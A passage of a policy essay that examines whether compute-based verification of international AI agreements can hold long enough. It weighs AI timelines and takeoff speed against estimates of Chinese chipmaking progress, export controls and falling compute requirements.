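# Whether Compute Verification Can Last Long Enough: The Role of AI Timelines and Takeoff Speed

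## What the verification window is and what "long enough" means

Compute verification is a proposed way to check that states and companies keep an agreement to limit artificial intelligence. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. A verifier would establish where the chips that provide it are and what their owners use them for. No such agreement exists. After the American and Chinese leaders met in Washington in September 2026, Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported little beyond a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue planned for November. Researchers have drafted much more ambitious agreements, most of which rely on the fact that building a leading AI model takes a large number of specialised chips, which only a few firms can make.

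The verification window is the period in which compute verification can work. It opens once the checking methods and a deal are both in place. It closes when inspectors can no longer keep track, either because chipmaking has spread too far or because a dangerous model needs too little compute. Whether a ten-year window is long enough depends on when the AI that people worry about arrives and how long they need to hold it back.

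### Why chips are easier to check than data or algorithms

In a training run, thousands of chips work together for weeks or months to adjust an AI model's internal numbers to fit huge amounts of data. Besides compute, a run needs data and algorithms, the methods by which the model learns. The best-known argument for governing AI through chips, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), rests mostly on comparing compute with these other two inputs. Anyone with a dataset or a published method can copy it at almost no cost, and no government can recall the copies. The paper's example is the failed American attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. A chip, by contrast, is a physical object. While one user is using its capacity, nobody else can, and whoever holds the chip can cut off everyone else.

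Sastry and colleagues call this property excludability and add three more. Large clusters of chips are detectable because they draw so much power. A cluster of 20,000 H100s (an Nvidia data-centre chip) draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Clusters are also quantifiable, since an inspector can count the chips and look up how many operations each performs per second to work out how large a training run the site could have completed. Finally, the chips' supply chain is extremely concentrated.

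That chain starts with design, where Nvidia held over 90% of the market for data-centre AI processors in early 2024, according to Sastry and colleagues. The next step is fabrication, which prints the circuits onto silicon. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use very short-wavelength light to draw the finest patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML builds these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory in the same package, and only a few companies make it. A newcomer has to match each of these steps or buy from a company that has. Sastry and colleagues say this concentration could change.

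Although chips are physical, an owner can hide them by putting a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and an inspector who finds the building still does not know what the machines are computing. Running a finished model also takes far less compute than training one. Sastry and colleagues suggest that a single copy may need only a few dozen chips, which is why proposals concentrate on detecting the training run before there is a model to copy.

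### What inspectors would check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification as any process or tool that gives one party more confidence that another is following the rules. For limits on AI development, this means checking where the chips are, how they are used and how large the training runs are.

To check where chips are, inspectors can visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. A chip can also report its own rough position by exchanging timed signals with servers around the world, though an owner who extracts the chip's secret key can fake the result. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for hidden data centres, because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, while new chips all come from the same narrow supply chain.

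To check how the chips are used, the verifier re-runs a sample of the work in the owner's log on hardware that both sides trust. The verifier can also cap the data connection between groups of chips, leaving enough capacity to answer users' questions but too little to coordinate a large training run. The owner then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run, which limits the size of any hidden run. Inspectors could start counting almost at once, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the same report, whereas chips that resist tampering by a state still need development.

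*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that sets numerical limits for these checks. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that wants AI development halted. Superintelligence here means AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At the lower rate, 16 H100s would pass the 10^22 threshold in about 18 days but would need about five years to reach 10^24. Reaching 10^24 in a month would require hiding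 around 1,000 chips.

### Consent and denial

Checks on chip use require the consent of the state under inspection. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, distinguish unilateral verification, such as satellite imagery and espionage, from cooperative verification, in which a "Prover" demonstrates compliance to a "Verifier". Unilateral methods can reveal the broad scale of a rival's data centres but very little about the computations inside.

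Export controls use the same supply chain for a different purpose. A government that denies chips to a rival hopes to manage without needing an agreement to verify. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued for export controls in a 2025 submission, writing that "the strategic window for export controls is now" and estimating that powerful AI might emerge by 2027. Scher and Thiergart partly agree. They write that with strong chip controls and very tight security around finished models, the United States might be able to govern frontier AI through domestic law alone, at least in the short term.

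Denial and verification by consent need different kinds of concentration. Denial works only while one side and its allies control the supply chain, and it fails once the rival makes enough good chips of its own. Verification by consent depends much less on who owns the factories. It requires that the governments with large stocks of chips, or the means of making them, are few enough to all sign an agreement and admit inspectors. If China completed its own chip industry, denial would no longer work, but verification by consent could continue, provided China had joined the agreement and let inspectors count what its factories produced. A chip factory in a country outside the agreement weakens both approaches.

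Proposals often combine verification with export controls. The draft by Scher and colleagues applies verification to members and export controls to everyone else. They argue that a deal between two countries would not be enough, because an American pause alone might buy six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries without global enforcement perhaps a couple of years before the next developer did. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from a forecasting group, recommends a deal called Plan A, which begins with the United States and China. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview summary, the deal would later include every country with a major AI programme or a part of the chip supply chain, and about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that states could declare. Export controls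 and verification conflict somewhat, since a country cut off from foreign chips has a stronger reason to build its own industry, and success would add factories for inspectors to cover.

### Timelines, takeoff speed and the central claim

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone, ideally given as a probability distribution over dates. The milestone in most of this debate is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. That definition is too loose to forecast directly, so forecasters choose narrower milestones, and two people with "ten-year timelines" may be predicting quite different events.

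Takeoff speed is how long AI takes to get from a first stated milestone to far beyond human ability. The AI Futures Project measures it from the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, to an AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites the group's estimate that this takes a year and a half at full speed. The reason to expect such speed is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building its successors. The estimate is uncertain, however. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the group has published several forecasts, whose median takeoff ranges from 9 to 18 months. They also leave a one-in-ten chance of a much longer takeoff, with the 90th percentile ranging from 3.6 to 15.5 years across forecasts.

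The central claim is that short timelines and a fast takeoff favour verification, while long timelines or a slow takeoff with many mid-size actors close the verification window too soon. On this view, if transformative AI arrives within a few years, nobody will have had time to duplicate TSMC and ASML, and a handful of governments can still account for nearly all the chips that matter. If it takes twenty years, other countries will have time to build chip industries, and better algorithms will let small clusters do what only the largest can do today. A slow takeoff also makes verification harder. If the leaders need years to get from automated research to something far beyond human ability, the companies and states behind them will reach automated research in the meantime with their own compute, and inspectors will have many more parties to watch.

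Scher and colleagues support part of this when they warn that hardware proliferation and looser supply bottlenecks become more likely the longer an agreement is delayed. But the essay *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* argues that in a fast takeoff, policy on who makes the chips comes too late to matter. In a gradual one, with AI adding 1–5% to annual economic growth by 2030, the technology spreads everywhere long before anyone gains a decisive advantage. This is a good objection to denying chips for economic advantage. It is a weaker objection to verification, because inspectors in a gradual takeoff would still need to know where the chips are.

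### The four quantities and the test

To judge whether the window is long enough, one needs three dates and a duration:

- R, the date when verification is ready and agreed. This is the later of two dates, since working methods are no use without signatures, nor signatures without methods.
- A, the date when the critical AI would arrive if nobody held it back.
- H, the holding period, for which the limit must stay verifiable in order to achieve its purpose.
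- C, the date when the window closes.

Verification has to be ready no later than the critical AI arrives, and the arrival date plus the holding period must fall no later than closure:

R ≤ A

A + H ≤ C

The first condition is strict because, as Scher and colleagues explain, once somebody has trained a dangerous model, an agreement must control the running of models as well as their training, which takes far more intrusive measures. Starting an agreement a year late is therefore worse than losing one year of protection.

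The holding period, H, varies widely between proposals. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that AI companies adopt common limits and not cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a set milestone. Under that proposal, H depends on how research goes and has no fixed end date. Plan A delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, a hold of ten years, and the MIRI draft contemplates a hold of decades. In Plan A the deal comes in 2029, so R falls a year before A and the scenario passes the first condition. It passes the second only if compute verification still works in 2040. A twenty-year hold starting in 2030 would need it to work in 2050.

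The window may also close sooner than the state of the chip industry suggests. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's models with under 10^26 operations each. By the arithmetic above, that is still about 100,000 H100s for a month, but it is less than outsiders had generally estimated. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, called the news bad for agreements that rest on compute verification, since Plan A assumes that unmonitored chips are too few to be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that the implications depend on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need, and that the strongest models had probably used more than 10^26 operations.

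An agreement can also fail while inspectors still know where every chip is. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rivals whose stock of compute keeps growing. The more compute a cheating country has, the faster it can reach the frozen frontier, and the less time the other side has to respond. In the worked example, a follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months two years later. Monitoring has to be closer when there is less time to respond, and once that time drops below 6.89 months, monitoring costs more than a country gains from the deal. That happens in month 18.9, or in month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. Plan A's full pause on frontier development, from 2035 to 2040, lasts longer than either, at 60 months. Gan presents the inputs as a scenario, not as estimates, so the direction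 of the effect is more reliable than the specific months.

The central claim concerns only the second condition. An earlier arrival makes A + H ≤ C easier to meet but R ≤ A harder. Together, the conditions require R ≤ A ≤ C − H, so the critical AI must arrive between R and C − H. If the window, C − R, is shorter than the holding period, H, no arrival date satisfies both conditions.

Suppose, for illustration, that verification is ready in 2031, the window closes in 2041, and the holding period is six years. Verification then lasts long enough if the critical AI arrives between 2031 and 2035. If it arrives in 2028, the chip industry is highly concentrated but there are no inspectors yet. If it arrives in 2038, inspectors lose track of compute three years into the hold. With a ten-year hold, like Plan A's, the critical AI would have to arrive in 2031.

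## Estimating when chipmaking will spread

The verification window can close if too many chips come from factories that inspectors cannot see, or if compute needs fall. The first is easier to date because chip factories take years to build, and their owners and suppliers announce plans well in advance. Nearly all the evidence concerns China, which has tried hardest to build a complete chip industry outside the American-led supply chain. The estimate depends on when China could make leading AI chips in bulk with its own equipment, and whether inspectors would lose track of chips if it did.

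### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

The extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light in ASML's machines has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres in the previous generation of deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with extremely precise mirrors. It also needs a light source strong enough to expose wafers at commercial speed.

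Reuters reported in December 2025 that former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV lithography machine in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen, China, using parts from older ASML machines. StratNews Global's *China's 'Manhattan Project' Targets Semiconductors*, which draws on the Reuters report, says the team finished the prototype in early 2025. It produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip, and the team was still struggling to copy Western suppliers' precision optics. The Chinese government wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*.

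The public news since then has been modest. In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, showed an EUV light source and claimed that 90% of its components were Chinese. The source delivers 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reported that this performance falls far short of commercial requirements and that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, said that China announced a new DUV machine a few years ago but that he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

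I would not read much into such announcements in either direction.

A start-up seeking money has reason to exaggerate its progress, while the Shenzhen project is secret and could be further along than anything shown publicly. Even after producing a first working chip, China would still be far from having a factory full of reliable machines.

### Making do with older machines

A factory without EUV can still make fairly fine circuits by patterning the same layer several times. In self-aligned quadruple patterning, the factory coats the sides of each printed line with a thin film and then removes the line, leaving two finer lines. Repeating the process gives four. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has filed patents on this technique, according to Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026).

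Repeated patterning adds steps that take machine time, and each one can introduce a defect. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, expects the technique to keep SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, at roughly the 5-nanometre class until at least the end of the decade. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its Rubin chips.

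Defects also limit how large a chip can be. If they fall at random with density D, the share of dies (single pieces of silicon) of area A that work, known as the yield, is roughly:

yield = e^(−D × A)

In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone dies work, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work at the same defect density. Defects therefore reduce yield most for AI processors, which use large dies. Huawei's Ascend 910C used two dies of about 665 mm² each, and its successor, the Ascend 950, uses two of about 400 mm². At the defect density in the example, the smaller dies would raise the yield from about 18% to 35%, but they also make the processor smaller.

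Most of the DUV machines behind this production are foreign. IFP, an American think tank, calls DUV immersion equipment (the most advanced kind of DUV machine) the most significant chokepoint in making AI chips, and notes that export controls still do not cover the whole of China. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would extend them. China could not soon replace the foreign machines with its own. A Shanghai company delivered its first five immersion machines in July 2026, and a factory is now testing them on 28-nanometre chips, a much older class, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) put Chinese output at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130.

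Huawei also hopes to get around the lithography problem by stacking one layer of processor circuits on another. It calls this LogicFolding and aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031 with two 5-nanometre-class dies. Export controls do not cover most of the tools for bonding the layers, and Chinese firms have long experience in packaging chips. But a stack works only if both dies work, and at the yields in Epoch AI's example, that would be true of about half of the stacks made from phone dies and about 1% of those made from 800 mm² dies. Huawei is therefore starting with phones and plans its first stacked AI chip for 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship one on a much finer process.

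### High-bandwidth memory

Memory is the tighter constraint for now. An AI processor sits idle while it waits for data, so the leading chips are placed beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which pass data through thousands of short connections. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took effect around the end of 2024. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

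Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, of which only about 240,000 will contain Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 will use slower memory that Chinese factories can supply, and the remaining 510,000 will depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM. Huawei has also obtained processors from abroad. McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024.

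Chinese memory production is growing fast. CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, put about 5,000 wafers a month into HBM at the end of 2025 and will reach 100,000 a month in 2028, according to forecasts that Epoch AI uses. On those figures, Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei could get domestically in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computation per gigabyte of memory would grow from 2.7 times to about 9, because its processors improve faster. Multiplying the two ratios gives a gap in total computing power of nearly 200 times in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028. Even with more memory, Huawei would therefore be short of good processors, and lithography would still be the constraint.

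### What China makes and what it can use

A widely repeated forecast is that Huawei will produce computing power equal to 4% of Nvidia's total in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper in favour of tighter controls, cites both figures. They come from a deliberately generous scenario in McGuire's analysis, in which Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. His median case is under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

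Epoch AI's later estimate also puts Huawei's 2026 output at just under 4% of Nvidia's, using a different method. It converts each company's chips into the number of H100s with the same peak performance, which gives 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. At the extremes of the uncertainty range, the figure reaches 6%. The estimate includes the chips with foreign memory, and with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output stays around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

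Epoch AI also considers an optimistic case for 2030, in which China starts 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in a year, only 12–18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

Chinese developers can use far more compute than China makes. IFP puts the American lead at 50–100 times in production but only about 10 times in access, and attributes the difference to four leaks:

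- The United States has approved sales of some powerful chips to China, including Nvidia's H200.
- Smugglers bring in chips that it has not approved.
- Foreign chip factories may be making AI chips for companies that act as fronts for Chinese buyers.
- Chinese companies rent advanced chips in data centres abroad. The White House has asserted that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips in Thailand.

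Smuggling is the hardest of these to measure. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At the power draw of an H100 cluster, that is about 1.2 million H100s, more than Huawei's estimated output for 2026, and newer chips do more computation per watt. Part of the evidence is trade data. The value of servers China records arriving from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records sending to China, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them. Such mismatches are normal, and the category includes ordinary servers. But the servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000–450,000 each on average, which suggests they were AI hardware.

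### The November 2026 rule and the next four years

The US Commerce Department announced a rule to address several of these leaks on 16 November 2026 and published it three days later. Kurland (2026), in *New Export Controls on Remote Access*, describes its purpose as restricting China's remote access to advanced compute. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of 2 December 2026, the rule closes the loophole that let Chinese developers rent American chips in overseas data centres. It also requires licences for five countries with a high risk of diversion, mostly in Southeast Asia, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories.

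*U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026) reported that enforcement will depend heavily on the Commerce Secretary, who has wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards. The first effects were quick. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. They add that a Chinese company may still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

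Rhodium Group has estimated the 2030 ratio of compute installed in the United States to all compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent, under two US policies. Under the transactional policy, the US government lets Chinese firms rent American chips, but only through large American cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, it shuts off remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Rhodium gives two estimates for each policy, depending on how well China expands its own chip production.

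| Policy | US lead in 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese expansion | 2030, strong Chinese expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7x | 5x | 3x |
| Strict enforcement | 12x | 17x | 5x |

In 2027 the lead depends mostly on American policy, since strict enforcement doubles it from 6x to 12x. By 2030 Chinese production matters more. Strict enforcement with strong Chinese expansion leaves a 5x lead, the same as a transactional policy with weak expansion. Rhodium Group thinks a muddled course between the two policies is most likely.

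Epoch AI counts everything Nvidia makes, wherever it goes, while Rhodium Group counts only what is installed in the United States and includes all the chips available to Chinese firms, not just Huawei's. The strong expansion may therefore look too fast beside Epoch AI's figures, in which Nvidia still makes about seven times as much as Huawei in 2030 even if Nvidia stops growing in 2028.

Verification depends more on knowing where the chips are than on the size of the American lead. The transactional policy gives China more compute but puts much of it in data centres run by American companies, which can record who uses it. Strict enforcement gives China less compute, but a larger share of it would be Chinese-made or smuggled. A government that wants to outcompete China could therefore reasonably choose a different policy from one that wants to prepare for inspections.

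### Whether export controls speed up self-reliance

Critics of export controls argue that the controls will make China stop needing foreign chips sooner. Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, and their money and engineering feedback help Huawei improve its products. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the best-known advocate of this view. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) covers a report with a similar conclusion about the controls so far.

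Anthropic replies that China's drive for self-sufficiency began before the controls. Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and its national chip investment fund years earlier, and Chinese chipmakers remain far behind despite this funding. Anthropic also quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's push for self-sufficiency. Both sides have a commercial interest, since Nvidia wants to sell to China and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

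The history of the EUV project fits either account. StratNews Global describes the prototype as the result of a six-year government programme, which puts its start around 2019. That was before the broad American chip controls of October 2022 but after the United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to block sales of EUV machines to China.

Export controls can reduce China's chip output this decade and still increase the effort that goes into replacing foreign machines in the next, so low output in 2026 does not settle whether controls will delay or hasten Chinese self-sufficiency. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) takes roughly this position, arguing that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. An agreement that has to hold through the 2030s depends more on when China can make chips without foreign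 machines than on how many it makes this decade. A policy that halved Chinese output in 2027 but brought self-sufficiency forward from 2037 to 2033 would hurt such an agreement more than it helped.

### What would close the window

If China had a complete chip industry, other countries could no longer deny it chips, but verification might still be possible if China admitted inspectors. They would have a manageable number of places to watch, because the Chinese industry is also concentrated. SMIC makes China's most advanced processors, CXMT makes most of its HBM, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of domestic AI compute production.

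Counting the chips those factories make would still be difficult. An inspector can see how many wafers go in, but the number of good chips depends on the yield, which the manufacturer knows best. If a factory reported a yield of 30% when the real figure was 35%, one good die in seven would go unreported. At Huawei's 2026 scale, that would equal about 125,000 H100s a year, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in a month. Inspectors could cross-check the count against memory, since every processor needs some, but half of Huawei's 2026 chips use a common type that is harder to trace than HBM. Inspectors would probably have to count finished chips inside the packaging plants.

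China's chip industry is already large enough to defeat the agreement if China stays outside it, largely regardless of whether China catches up with Nvidia. About 1,000 hidden H100s could break the MIRI draft's limit in a month, and that is roughly a thousandth of Huawei's estimated output for 2026.

Chip production in many countries would be harder to deal with than a second national industry, because each new producer adds a government that has to consent. Such a spread looks distant, since even China, despite enormous state funding, thousands of engineers and years of access to foreign equipment, still makes only a handful of immersion machines a year. A third country would need to buy its machines from the existing suppliers or, eventually, from China. An agreement could therefore postpone this spread if China restricted exports of its chipmaking tools as the Netherlands does now.

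Large stocks of untracked chips could make verification unworkable even if no new factories are built. IFP notes that technical verification works only if each side is confident that the other has no large unreported data centres, and it recommends a registry of AI chips and more intelligence work to find them. Rented chips are a smaller problem here than smuggled ones, because they sit in a known building whose host government can let inspectors in, while owners of smuggled chips have a strong incentive to hide them.

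### Three closing dates

The dates below are estimates of when China will be able to make competitive AI chips in large numbers with its own equipment. If China joins an agreement while it still needs foreign chips, and leaves or stops honouring it once it no longer does, the agreement would last only until then.

In the early scenario, chipmaking spreads in 2030. The Shenzhen prototype makes working chips in 2028, as the government intends, and factories use the design within two years. Alternatively, stacked processors and rapid growth in memory make EUV less important. Epoch AI's optimistic case and Rhodium Group's strong expansion case both describe much larger Chinese output by then. But Epoch AI does not expect Chinese EUV machines until after 2030, and going from a first chip to mass production in two years would be extraordinarily fast.

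**The middle estimate is 2035.** In this scenario, the prototype makes its first working chips in 2030, as people close to the project expect, and China needs another five years to make the machines reliable, build enough of them and equip factories. The five years are a judgement. The DUV programme suggests that getting from announcement to mass production is slow, and both sides of a forum debate about whether chip policy matters expected China to catch up substantially only after 2035.

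**The late estimate is 2040.** It assumes the experts Jo cites are right that China won't build a viable EUV machine within a decade, which means 2036 at the earliest, and that equipping factories takes several more years. Tighter controls on DUV machines, such as those in the MATCH Act, would make this date more likely by limiting what SMIC can do in the meantime.

If China stays in the agreement and keeps admitting inspectors, the window can last past all three dates, closing only when chipmaking spreads to countries outside the agreement. Smuggled chips shorten the window. If an agreement were signed in 2030, inspectors would have to find most of the chips that had gone missing by then before they could learn much from counting new ones.

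## Estimating how fast the compute needed falls

The verification window could close even if the chip industry stays as concentrated as it is now. If inspectors can account for all but a few hundred chips, an agreement works while training a dangerous model takes tens of thousands of chips, but fails once a few hundred are enough. Each year, algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that reduces the compute needed for a given capability, lowers the number of chips required.

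### The calculation

If methods improve by the same factor each year, then:

compute needed after t years = starting compute ÷ (yearly efficiency gain)^t

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24, a hundredth as much, in about 2.6 years (ln(100) ÷ ln(6)). Scher and Thiergart use an older estimate of threefold a year, which gives about 4.2 years.

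An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed completes about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days. The first run therefore needs about 32,000 H100s for 90 days, and the later one about 320. At 2025 prices, the chips cost about $1 billion for the first run and $10 million for the later one. The power draw falls from about 40 megawatts to 0.4 megawatts, no more than a large commercial building might use.

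The equivalent of about 16 million H100s was running worldwide at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If inspectors found 99.9% of that compute, they would still miss the equivalent of 16,000 H100s. That is too little to complete the first run in 90 days, but enough to complete the second 50 times in the same period.

### Where the rates come from

The first measurements came from image recognition. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. A later study, cited in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), extended the measurements to 2022 and found that the compute needed halved every nine months, or fell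 about 2.5-fold a year. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of language models.

Ho, Denain and their co-authors, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, wanted a measure that did not depend on any single test. They took 1,324 scores that 179 models had achieved on 38 benchmarks and fitted them to one scale, on which every model has a capability and every benchmark a difficulty. They then related capability to compute:

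capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute when the methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. A comparison of different-sized models that Meta trained with the same recipe, across three generations of its Llama family, gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. Each year, a developer could therefore reach the same capability with about a sixth of the compute needed the year before, because e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) is about six.

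The weak point in this estimate is k. The first two Llama generations imply gains of fivefold and fourfold, while Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold, and the full uncertainty range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but saw no strong reason to drop it. Because each generation contributes only four models, sixfold is a rough central figure, and fourfold or fivefold would be just as easy to defend.

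They also give a higher estimate, about ninefold a year, for the models with the most efficient methods at each date, whether or not they were the most capable. An inspector should probably worry more about this figure, because a hidden project short of chips would look for the method that needs the least compute. The table applies the formula to four of these rates. Its last column uses the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100s.

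| Yearly gain | Basis | Years from 32,000 chips to 320 | Years from 32,000 chips to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7x | Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 8.7 | 14.3 |
| 3x | Older language-model estimate | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| 6x | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 9x | Ho and colleagues, most efficient methods | 2.1 | 3.5 |

### What the formula assumes

A constant rate cannot continue forever. If the compute needed fell threefold a year for twenty years, a run that now takes 10^26 operations would take about 72 seconds on a single H100, which is implausible. A constant rate is a more reasonable assumption over a few years, but progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut compute needs 7.2-fold on its own, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. The rate could also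 rise as AI takes over more of the research, which would also make the critical AI arrive sooner.

The formula also applies the same rate to large and small runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help little in small runs and more in large ones. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a design that activates only part of the model at a time cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 at 10^25. If real innovations behave like this, savings measured on the largest runs will partly disappear as runs get smaller, and the fall to 320 chips will take longer than estimated in the table. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test this.

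Another assumption is that a hidden project has the best methods. Leading developers now publish much less than they did, and Pilz and colleagues note that their discoveries reach others mainly through leaks, departing employees and independent rediscovery. A project outside the leading companies may therefore be using methods a year or more out of date. On the other hand, Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, which learn partly from a stronger model's output, from their estimate. A developer who can learn from an existing model may need less compute than the estimated rate implies.

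The largest unknown is how much compute a dangerous capability would take today. An estimate that is off by a factor of ten moves the closing date by 1.3 years if the compute needed falls sixfold a year, and by 2.1 years if it falls threefold.

### Anthropic's disclosure and fixed thresholds

Anthropic said in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models took under 10^26 operations, which suggests that the starting figure may be too high for some capabilities. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reported that some of these models set new performance records. Earlier, in March 2025, the programmer Willison (2025) reported Anthropic as saying that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

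A treaty that banned training runs above 10^26 FLOP would have allowed most of the Claude models of 2026. Even if inspectors had checked every data centre and correctly reported full compliance, AI could still have become much more capable. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said of domestic law that a 10^26 threshold on its own can miss capable models, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's AI safety law, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 instead.

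David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that a threshold of 10^25 operations would burden smaller developers and favour richer ones. He put the leading models at around 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. A run of 10^25 operations takes about 3,200 H100s for 90 days. Those chips cost about $100 million to buy, though much less to rent, so the rule would reach mid-sized companies but few hobbyists or university groups. The benefit of the lower threshold would also be temporary. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations now would take less than 10^25 after about 1.3 years.

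The fall in compute needed is hard to estimate partly because developers get large gains from reinforcement learning, a second stage of training in which the model practises tasks after it has learned to predict text. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after the first stage but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. A compute limit has to count both stages, and according to the forum post by backslashN, Anthropic's figure does.

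In reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Fable 5.0, a stronger Anthropic model, took about 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and that methods developed since then cut the compute needed about threefold. By that estimate, matching Fable would now take about 10^26 operations. The worked example starts in roughly the right place if the dangerous capabilities begin around Fable's level or above it, but if they begin at the level of the weaker Claude models, a year or two of the window has already passed.

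### Why the leaders may stay ahead

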